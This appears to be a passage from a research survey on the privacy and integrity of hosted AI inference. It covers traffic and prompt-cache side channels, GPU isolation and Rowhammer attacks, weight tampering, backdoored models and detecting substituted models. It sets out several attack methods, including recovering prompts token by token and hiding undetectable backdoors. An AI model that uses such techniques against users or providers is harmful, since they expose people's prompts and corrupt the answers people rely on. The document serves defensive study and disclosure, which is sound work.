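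The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each of 28 language models, they trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of its encrypted replies, holding out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

Each classifier's score combines its precision and recall across all alarm thresholds, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Message sizes were much more useful than times, which alone gave scores of about 70% on average. The scores for Google's Gemini models, which sent about 18 to 56 tokens per message, were between 82% and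 84%.

These scores probably overstate how well an observer could recognise a broad subject, because nearly all the target questions call for much the same answer, while the Quora questions cover everything from rainbows to job screening. Telling money laundering apart from tax evasion would be a harder test. The experiment is better evidence that an observer can recognise one known question in different wordings.

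### What padding and grouping leave behind

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, as Cloudflare had. The researchers tested three defences on GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
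|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

These defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini, and grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or believe padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, even though the remaining score looks high.

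Random padding hides the lengths of individual tokens better than the length of the whole reply. Suppose a server adds between 0 and 15 random bytes to each of 200 messages. The padding averages 7.5 bytes per message, and its total will usually be within about 130 bytes of 1,500. An observer who subtracts 1,500 still has a fair estimate of the reply's length. Padding every message to the same size would hide token lengths completely, but an observer could still roughly estimate the reply's length from the number of messages. Neither method changes the timing of the messages.

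*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one. The attacker has an account on the same application as the victim and collects conversations along with the traffic they produce. The attacker then finds the stored examples whose traffic is most similar to the victim's, and has a language model write text that fits both the examples and the victim's traffic. This recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations, including the users' prompts. That figure combines measures of characters, phrases and meaning, so it is not the percentage of words recovered correctly. The attack also suits specialised applications because their conversations tend to be similar, as with medical questionnaires.

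Grouping tokens can itself leak information about the text if the group size depends on it. Some servers speed up replies by guessing several tokens ahead and keeping the correct guesses, so predictable passages arrive in larger groups. An abstract in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* describes an attack that used this pattern to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. When the model's replies varied little, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four token-guessing methods. With more random replies, it fell as low as 24%, compared with 2% by chance.

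*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) is based on recordings of 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten models. Using only the traffic from the replies, one classifier identified which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as code or a summary. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 17% by chance. Another classifier identified the model with about 96% accuracy, which could help an attacker choose the right training data for a method like NetEcho.

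The researchers also studied teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. With all the traffic measurements, the classifier identified the task about 85% of the time. Without message or data sizes, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so padding alone would not hide what the agents were doing. But accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the test agents were organised differently from those in the training data. The researchers also ran the models themselves, and each classifier always chose from a list that contained the right answer, whereas a real observer would see many conversations that fit nothing on the list.

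### How often would an alarm be right?

Sensitive topics are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or consider a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the topic. In a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering, a classifier that finds half of the 100 would give these results:

| False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
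|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

A classifier that is right about 99% of unrelated conversations would therefore be wrong in 199 of every 200 alarms.

McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 models, an observer who accepted finding only 5% to 20% of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. Their data can't establish this, because a test with no false alarms does not prove that the rate is zero. A common statistical rule puts the plausible upper limit at 3 divided by the number of cases tested. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions, the limit would be about 0.026%, or 256 false alarms per million conversations. If there were also 20 correct alarms, only 7% of all alarms would be right. The actual test was smaller, because many of the questions were used for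 training. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projection extrapolates from their test results and should be read conservatively.

Observing many of a person's conversations can make identification more reliable. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and independent errors, someone who has 100 conversations unrelated to the target topic would have about a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, but would be very unlikely to trigger three. The errors may not be independent, however, because a tax lawyer could trigger the same mistake every day. Some observers may also not care about precision. A government that questions everyone it flags can do a great deal of harm even if most of its flags are wrong.

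### When a fast reply gives a prompt away

Another customer of the same service can look for a different signal, which comes from prompt caching, where a server saves a model's intermediate results and reuses them. The results for each token depend only on that token and those before it, so the server can reuse them for another prompt with the same beginning, up to the first token that differs.

A server that processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second needs half a second to process a new 5,000-token prompt before it can start replying. If it has already cached the results for the first 4,750 tokens, it needs only a fortieth of a second to process the remaining 250. If customers share the cache, one who sends the opening of a confidential report and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that someone else recently sent the same text. This customer never sees the cached results, unlike someone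 who finds data left in GPU memory.

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching shared between accounts, as reported in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They used one account to send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. They then used a second account to send a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. They collected 250 of these times and 250 for completely new prompts.

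Gu and colleagues compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of replies in each set that have started by a given moment. If 80% of replies to the repeated prompts had started within 0.3 seconds but only 10% of replies to the new ones had, the gap at that moment would be 70 percentage points. They reported caching only if a gap as large as the one they measured would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they used a stricter limit when they ran several tests on the same service.

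| Widest sharing detected | Providers |
|---|---|
| Between unrelated customers | Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replicate |
| Within one organisation | Anthropic |
| None | Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

At OpenAI and Azure, cache sharing between customers affected a model that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini shared its cache only within an organisation, as the company's documentation said. The test found no difference in DeepSeek's response times even though DeepSeek had a separate cache for each user, so a negative result doesn't prove that a provider has no cache. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, and OpenAI stopped the sharing between customers before the researchers published.

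Detection worked well with prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens but was little better than chance with very short ones. The main risk is therefore to long texts that an attacker already has or can guess, such as a leaked contract or a company's standard instructions. Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown prompt token by token, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the first attempt puts the attacker's guess in the cache, making the second attempt fast whether or not the guess was right.

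### Recovering a prompt from the order of replies

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by looking at the order of replies instead of small timing differences. The inference server SGLang can prioritize waiting requests that have more of their prompt already in the cache. If an attacker sends many guesses at the next word together, the correct one moves ahead of the others. The attacker uses a language model on their own computer to suggest likely words, then repeats the process for the following word.

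The researchers tested this on their own server, which ran Llama 2 on one A100 GPU. They report an average success rate of 95% without any prior knowledge of the prompt, but that includes partial recoveries:

| Type of prompt | Recovered in full | Average guesses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in templates | 56 of 180 | 4,843 |
| Role descriptions with a question | 120 of 153 | 1,502 |
| Instructions for a task | 899 of 1,000 | 2,183 |

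The attack takes much less work when the attacker knows part of the prompt. When the researchers had a health application's prompt template, they needed only 60 guesses to find a user's gender, age, weight and height. An attacker could get such a template by using the same application.

A busy server makes the attack harder because new requests push older results out of memory. In the experiment, the attack recovered much less of each prompt with more than 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) examines how timing attacks become unreliable when requests compete for the same server. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud, where an attacker's guesses might go to a different GPU from the victim's prompt. Their result therefore shows a serious weakness in a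 shared company server but is weaker evidence about a large provider with thousands of GPUs.

### Keeping customers' caches apart

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user, which prevents one user from detecting another's prompts. They expect this to slow responses only slightly, because strangers rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. But prompts from users of the same application may all start with the same long instructions from the operator, and with separate caches the server has to process those instructions again for each user.

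*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the problem to servers labeling saved results by their text alone, so the same text from two customers gets the same label. The proposed system, KVGov, adds a secret value tied to the customer's login, so an attacker's guess no longer matches the victim's entry. A variant still lets customers share some results.

Another approach is to separate only sensitive text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes SafeKV, which tries to detect such text and shares the rest. This cut the extra delay from full separation by up to 40.58%. But the protection depends on the detector, which could miss an ordinary-looking sentence about a planned merger that may be more sensitive than a phone number.

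A server can also share the cache and hide the time it saves. *Mirage* (2026) explains why delaying only the first token doesn't work. If tokens are ready after 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds and the server holds the first until 0.4, all four go out together, and the burst reveals the delay. Mirage instead delays every token by the same amount, so these would go out at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 seconds. It delays only requests that look like probing, and groups them to hide their order. Ordinary users keep the faster replies, but the defence depends on recognising the attacker's requests.

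*Where the Savings Go* (2026) cites several more designs for sharing caches safely, including CachePrune and CacheSolidarity, both from 2026. Customers can't see which of these, if any, a provider uses, but they can run Gu and colleagues' audit, which cost less than $9 per test on the chat models in 2024. A positive result is strong evidence that the provider shares its cache, but a negative one doesn't show how the cache works, as in DeepSeek's case.

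## What can another customer on the same machine read or change?

In the worst published cases, another customer could read or change everything on the machine. Response times give other customers only hints about someone's prompts, but a failure in the separation between customers may expose prompts, weights and answers. The risk depends largely on what the provider lets customers do. People who use a chatbot or an API only send requests to software the provider runs, while customers who rent a GPU or upload their own model can run their own code on the provider's hardware. Most attacks on the separation between customers start with that kind of access.

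### How providers separate tenants

A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer with its own operating system. A hypervisor is a program that runs several virtual machines on one real machine and controls what each can use. A container is lighter and packages a program with the files it needs. All the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, the core that controls memory and devices, so a flaw in that kernel can affect every customer on the machine. Providers can also combine the two methods by using Kata Containers, which Nvidia describes as running in small virtual machines without sharing the host's kernel.

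Providers have several ways to give customers access to a GPU:

| Arrangement | What customers share | What keeps them apart |
|---|---|---|
| One customer per GPU | Nothing on the GPU at the same time | Clearing the GPU between customers |
| Partitioning (Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG) | One chip, divided into as many as seven parts | Separate processors and memory for each part |
| Time-sharing | The whole GPU, in turns | The driver and the GPU's page tables |
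| Running side by side (Nvidia's Multi-Process Service) | The whole GPU, at the same moment | The driver and the GPU's page tables |

A page table lists the physical memory location for each address a program uses. A customer's program can't reach another customer's data if its page table has no entry for that data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) notes that time-sharing saves money because one customer can use a GPU while another leaves it idle, and that common tools such as Google Kubernetes Engine support it. But both customers' data may stay in the same memory chips while they take turns.

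### Data left behind on the GPU

A GPU that doesn't clear its memory between programs can leak data from one to the next. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The flaw is named after local memory, which Nvidia calls shared memory. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory when one program's kernel finished and another's began, so a kernel that read it before writing to it could get the previous program's data.

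On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers recovered about 5.5 MB each time a kernel ran, or about 181 MB over one question to a 7-billion-weight model running on llama.cpp. They used the data to reconstruct the model's answer. A language model's last layer turns a list of numbers into the next token, and that layer's weights are public if the model is. Someone who recovers the list can therefore repeat the final calculation and get the same token.

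When the researchers published, Apple's M3 and A17 chips already had a fix, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked data. Imagination fixed its driver in December 2023, and Qualcomm released new firmware for some devices. AMD planned to offer an optional mode from March 2024 that clears the memory between programs and stops them from running side by side.

The researchers did not observe the leak on Nvidia GPUs, which most AI clouds use, so the flaw mattered more for phones and personal computers, where the attacker could be another app. The attacker's kernel did not read outside the memory that the GPU had assigned to it, so a bounds check would not have detected the leak.

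### Shared services at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP

In 2024, the security company Wiz tested three AI platforms that run customers' own models or training jobs and found a different weakness. The services around the containers were sometimes a bigger problem than the containers themselves.

| Platform | Cause | What Wiz could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | A container could obtain the credentials of the machine it ran on | Other customers' models and data in the same cluster |
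| Replicate | A container shared a network connection to a queue that held several customers' requests | Other customers' prompts and answers, to read or alter |
| SAP AI Core | Internal services trusted any connection from inside the network | Customers' files and cloud credentials, and control of the cluster |

On Hugging Face, Wiz got its code to run by uploading a model as a pickle file. On the other two platforms, running customers' code was part of the service. A provider that runs customers' code has to assume that some of its containers are hostile, but these platforms' internal services trusted requests from containers almost as much as requests from the provider's own staff.

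Replicate's queue is the clearest case where one tenant could change another's answer. An altered entry would have looked like an ordinary result to the customer who received it. All three companies fixed the problems before Wiz published its findings, and Wiz did not report that criminals had used them.

### A flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit

Containers normally need extra software to use a GPU. On many AI servers, that software is the Nvidia Container Toolkit. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0.

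When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrative rights. In the vulnerable versions, this helper wrongly accepted settings from the container's own files, a flaw that involved no memory error. An attacker who made a container could use those settings to make the helper load and run their code with the same rights. That access let the attacker read or change the data and models of every other customer on the machine.

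The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, and version 1.17.8 fixed it. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had a vulnerable version. Fewer were at risk from strangers, because a company that runs only its own containers has no other tenants who could attack it. The flaw was most serious for providers that accept containers from anyone and put several customers on one machine. If each customer's containers and their helper run in a separate small virtual machine, a similar escape would reach only that virtual machine, which no other customer uses.

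### How Rowhammer changes a neighbour's data

Even when software keeps every customer within bounds, errors in the memory chips can leave their data unprotected. DRAM, the main memory of computers and GPUs, stores each bit as electrical charge in a tiny cell. The cells form rows, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Each opening makes the neighbouring rows leak a little charge. This usually does no harm because the chip recharges every row at regular intervals. But if a program opens one row often enough between two recharges, a bit in the next row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, an effect called Rowhammer.

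The effect has become easier to cause as cells have shrunk. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which it took about 139,000 openings to flip a bit in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, but only about 4,800 in LPDDR4, a newer type for mobile devices.

Their own experiment was the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. GPUs respond to each memory request more slowly than CPUs do, which leaves fewer chances to open a row. Lin and colleagues measured about 22 milliseconds between recharges. A bank, one of the sections into which the chips are divided, needs about 45 nanoseconds between openings:

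22,000,000 ns ÷ 45 ns ≈ 490,000 openings

A single GPU thread reached about a fifth of that, but many threads together came close to the limit. The memory has a built-in defence, Target Row Refresh, which detects rows that are opened unusually often and recharges their neighbours early. The researchers evaded it by spreading their accesses over many rows.

They found eight flips in the four banks they tested. The card has between 192 and 384 banks, depending on how one counts its memory channels, so the test covered only 1% to 2% of them.

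### One flipped bit in a model

A single flip can ruin a model because of the way computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent (the power of two that sets the scale), and ten give the digits. The stored exponent is 15 higher than the real one. A weight of 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 14:

| Bit that flips | Stored exponent | New weight |
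|---|---|---|
| None | 01110 (14) | 0.5 |
| Last of the ten digits | 01110 (14) | about 0.5005 |
| First of the five exponent bits | 11110 (30) | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |

The first exponent bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical model. Flipping it multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536. Only one of the 16 bits does this much damage, so a random flip will often have little effect.

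Lin and colleagues tested five image-recognition models and lowered the accuracy of each by between 56 and 80 percentage points with a single bit flip. On the attack's website, they give the example of a fall from 80% to 0.1%. The size of the drop probably depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. AlexNet normally classifies only about 56% of test images correctly, so a drop of 56 points takes its accuracy to almost zero.

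Bit flips can lower a model's accuracy, which an operator who tested the model would soon notice, as with the overwritten weights in the planted-overflow experiments. But *GPUBreach* also cites an attack that used bit flips to make language models ignore their safeguards.

### From one flip to the whole machine

The eight flips in the earlier experiment gave an attacker few choices. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues produced an average of 129 flips per bank, about 64 times the earlier rate. They worked out which rows are physically next to each other so they could disturb a row from both sides, and they attacked many banks at once. They also tested 25 Ampere and Ada graphics cards. Nearly all the A6000 cards were vulnerable, so the single card in the earlier experiment was not faulty.

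With more flips to choose from, an attacker can target a page table instead of a weight. Nvidia GPUs keep page tables in the GPU's own memory, where Rowhammer can reach them. Suppose an entry maps an attacker's address to page 12, or 01100 in binary. If the first digit flips, the entry points to page 28 (11100) instead. If page 28 contains the attacker's own page table, the attacker can edit that table and add an entry for any page on the GPU. The hard part is getting a page table into the right place, and both *GDDRHammer* and *GPUBreach* devote much of their research to how Nvidia's driver places page tables.

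After that, the GPU's memory protection no longer stops the attacker. In the *GPUBreach* tests, the researchers copied a language model's weights and stole secret keys from an Nvidia encryption library while another program was using it.

An attacker can then take over the host computer. Each page-table entry also has a field that records whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the computer's main memory. Hu and colleagues changed this field and gained access to all of main memory. This works only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. Schneier writes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default in BIOS settings, which control a computer's hardware before the operating system starts.

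Turning on the IOMMU does not stop GPUBreach. Nvidia's driver has to let the GPU write to some of the driver's own data in main memory, and the driver trusts that data. The researchers used the GPU to put false values in it, which made the driver write outside its buffers in the Linux kernel. This gave them a root shell, and with it full control of the machine.

### When error correction is not enough

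For a year, the main defence was error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits with each group of data. The ECC on these GPUs could repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. GPUHammer and GPUBreach produced only tens to hundreds of flips per gigabyte, and neither worked with ECC on.

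GPUThor, from the same University of Toronto group, produced up to 23,500 times as many flips as GPUHammer, CyberInsider (2026) reports. The increase matters so much because the number of groups with several flips grows much faster than the number of flips. Suppose ECC protects 32 bytes at a time and the flips fall at random:

| Flips per gigabyte | Groups with two flips | Groups with three flips |
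|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00015 | Practically none |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000 | About 14,500 | About 140 |

Two flips in a group usually stop the program, so the attacker can cause an outage. With three, the ECC may miss the error or "repair" the wrong bit, and the program continues with false data. Some rows are much weaker than others, which makes real flips uneven, so groups with several flips should be more common than the table suggests. GPUThor caused crashes and also took over the host with root privileges.

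ECC still blocks the weaker attacks and makes the strongest one harder. It slows a GPU by up to 10% and reduces its usable memory by 6%, or about 3 GB on an A6000.

### Which GPUs and clouds are at risk?

All four attacks used GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstation cards:

| Attack | Cards tested | ECC | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | One A6000 | Off | Image models with almost no correct answers |
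| GDDRHammer | 25 Ampere and Ada cards | Off | Access to all of the host's memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | Off | Full control of the host, with the IOMMU on |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | On | Crashes and full control of the host |

The largest AI services mostly use server GPUs such as the A100 and H100, which have high-bandwidth memory (HBM). None of these attacks has flipped a bit on those GPUs. HBM is not immune, since Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which HBM2 chips flipped bits after about 20,000 openings, but nobody has published a way to flip bits in HBM from a program running on the GPU. Kaspersky reports that GPUThor's creators think their method could in theory work on newer GPUs than the ones they tested.

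Cloud providers also rent out workstation cards. *GPUBreach* found two providers, which it does not name, that offered A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. The study did not include attacks on either provider's customers. Its tests assumed programs that take turns on a GPU connected directly to the host, as in a workstation or a shared group of containers. They did not cover MIG or Nvidia's system for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, so the results don't show whether a neighbour could reach a customer's data under either one.

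Giving each customer a whole GPU keeps customers from flipping bits in each other's weights, but it doesn't stop a customer from using their own GPU to attack the host. If customers run in containers, a takeover of the host exposes everyone else on it.

Nvidia confirmed the problem after Lin and colleagues reported it in January 2025. In an advisory that July, quoted in The Hacker News' *GPUHammer*, Nvidia said the risk varies with the memory chip, platform and system settings. It recommended turning on ECC for workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta to Blackwell, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. When the GPUBreach researchers reported their host-takeover attack in November 2025, Nvidia replied that it might update the advisory. Google paid the researchers a $600 reward.

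The GPUThor team reported the attack to Nvidia on April 29, 2026, and made it public only after Nvidia published new guidance in August. By then, Nvidia had spent a year recommending ECC as the answer (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). That advice was sound for the attacks known at the time, but operators should be careful about treating a single setting as a permanent fix.

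### Why Rowhammer is not a buffer overflow

A buffer overflow and a Rowhammer attack can both corrupt a model's weights. The overflow writes to memory that the program should not touch. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker only reads their own memory, which is allowed, but the repeated reads electrically disturb nearby memory cells and change the victim's data.

This attack therefore needs different defences. A bounds check, a memory-safe language or a design like GPUArmor looks for forbidden accesses, and this attack makes none. A developer can remove an overflow with a few lines of code, but changing an inference server's code doesn't strengthen its memory cells, so better defences have to come from the memory and the hardware that controls it. Newer standards let the memory request extra time to recharge busy rows, but Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system in 2025 that used the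 more advanced methods.

The last stage of GPUBreach does involve an ordinary memory error. Nvidia's driver used false values from the GPU without checking them, which led it to write out of bounds. Checking those values first would block this route to the host, but the same bit flips could still expose everything on the GPU.

### Eclypsium's altered answers

Most of the bit-flip experiments on models made them useless. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that instead made models give misleading answers. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two examples. In one, altered weights made a model give a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, a model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium said that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users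 notice nothing.

Coding assistants could be a target too. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's warning that a small change could make a model write a particular kind of insecure code. Accuracy tests would probably miss such a narrow change.

But the demonstration assumed a great deal of access. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), refers to a "sufficiently privileged component" that changes the weights in memory after the usual checks. Operators often verify a model file when they load it, but that check can't detect later changes to the copy in memory. The component could be the operating system, a graphics driver or firmware (the software built into a device). An ordinary tenant controls none of these, so the attacker would have to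 be an insider, a supplier, or someone who had already broken into the host.

An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block them. The objection is somewhat surprising, because Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that Nvidia was its partner in the demonstration, but the two positions are compatible. Memory protections can stop an outsider from reaching the weights, while Eclypsium described what happens after an attacker controls the software that enforces some of those protections.

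Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. But two independent hardware-security experts endorsed its findings, according to 何, and other research shows how a customer might get the access Eclypsium assumed. The Container Toolkit flaw and GPUBreach each gave a customer administrative rights on the host. Comparing the weights in memory with the original file would reveal such a change only if the comparison doesn't depend on software the attacker already controls.

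## Can a customer tell whether the remote computation was done honestly?

A customer can usually catch a provider that cheats often, but not one that falsifies a few carefully chosen answers. Integrity, meaning whether the result is what the provider promised, is separate from secrecy. A provider could keep every prompt confidential and still answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. A company hired to train a model could protect the training data and still return a model with a hidden flaw. Comparing the weights in memory with the original file doesn't help, because customers can't inspect the provider's memory and the flaw may already be in the original file.

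### A sticker on a stop sign

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who sends a network design to a training company and accepts the trained model if it scores well on test images the company has never seen.

The researchers trained traffic-sign detectors on a set of 8,612 US images. They added copies of the training pictures with a small sticker on the sign and labelled the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs.

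| Sticker used as trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

All three models would probably pass a test of overall accuracy. A more detailed test might expose the bomb version, because its accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was only 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the honest model. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

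Retraining weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The researchers took a backdoored model for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer might. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary signs but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker. When the researchers strengthened the neurons that responded to the sticker, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the sticker and 68.3% on ordinary signs.

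### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An inspector might find those neurons, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can be much better hidden. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key and sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

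"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. Suppose an inspector receives a model that may come from an honest or a dishonest trainer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell which it is noticeably better than by guessing. A program counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs cover two situations:

| What the inspector can use | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
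|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers (black-box) | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| The weights, design and training data (white-box) | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random features | Certain problems, including some that underlie newer encryption methods, are hard to solve |

The black-box version uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a component that treats part of the input as a signature of the rest and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. An inspector without the key has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the component, but might notice it by examining the network.

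The white-box version hides the backdoor in the random numbers that the trainer uses. One kind of network it covers calculates a label like this:

label = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers, and training sets the wᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses the gᵢ so that adding a secret list of numbers to x shifts each inner bracket by a whole number plus about one half, which reverses the sign of each cosine. For example, a bracket of 0.1 gives cos 36°, or 0.81, and a bracket of 0.6 gives cos 216°, or −0.81. The total therefore changes sign too, and a rejected loan becomes an approved one. To an inspector without the secret list, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers.

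A bank could therefore receive a backdoored model even with proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. To prevent this, the bank could supply the random numbers itself or have several parties generate them together. That works when the bank is only renting computing power, but it is much harder when the bank relies on the trainer's expertise to design the process.

The white-box proof does not apply directly to today's language models because it covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends the idea to larger networks, but its method for these relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable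 Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes working code for the cosine network that leaves out the link to the hard mathematical problem on which the proof depends. The 2022 result therefore rules out a test that finds every backdoor, but it does not show that anyone can hide one this well in a current language model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't detect a backdoor might try to remove it with a little extra training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this can fail, because a trainer can rebuild any network so that the standard training method leaves its weights unchanged. The customer could also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works only if the noise is large compared with the change that triggers the backdoor, and a trainer who knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger.

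*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a better approach, which removes a backdoor's effects without detecting the backdoor, much as washing your hands removes germs you can't see. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model answers 0 for an input of 7. The customer randomly splits 7 into two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and submits those instead. The model answers 6 and 15, which add up to the correct 21. The attacker prepared a false answer for 7 but can't predict which numbers the customer will submit. Repeating this with other splits guards against an occasional wrong answer.

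The method works without access to the model's weights, but the true answers must have a simple structure. The proofs cover answers close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain yes-or-no rules such as small decision trees. Nobody knows a similar way to split a request for legal advice into random pieces and add up the replies.

### When the provider runs a cheaper model

A company that hosts a model can cheat by running a smaller one from the same family, such as an 8-billion-weight model that takes up 16 GB instead of a 70-billion-weight model that takes up 140 GB. It could also compress the larger model through quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, the larger model shrinks to 35 GB, but each weight can take only 16 different values. The compressed model's answers are usually similar to the original's, so the change is hard to notice.

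Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared several ways to detect such substitutions:

| Test | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing style | Right only 49–52% of the time when comparing compressed and original models, which is no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | A hidden instruction can give it another name, and models rarely know their own size |
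| Compare the statistical distribution of many answers | Has almost no power when only 20% of answers come from a compressed model |
| Run a standard exam | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and 77.8% when compressed |
| Compare log probabilities, which record how likely the model considered each token | The provider has to reveal them, and the customer needs a trusted copy of the model |

The first four tests use only the text of the answers, which is weak evidence because a language model's output is partly random. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of the original model's answers and 12% of the compressed model's. If the provider uses the compressed model for a fifth of requests, the phrase appears in 10.4% of answers. The gap is a fifth as large as it would be if the provider used the compressed model for every request, so the customer needs about 25 times as many answers to detect it.

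Honest providers may also differ in their software, hidden instructions or randomness settings. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with the randomness turned off, and the outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

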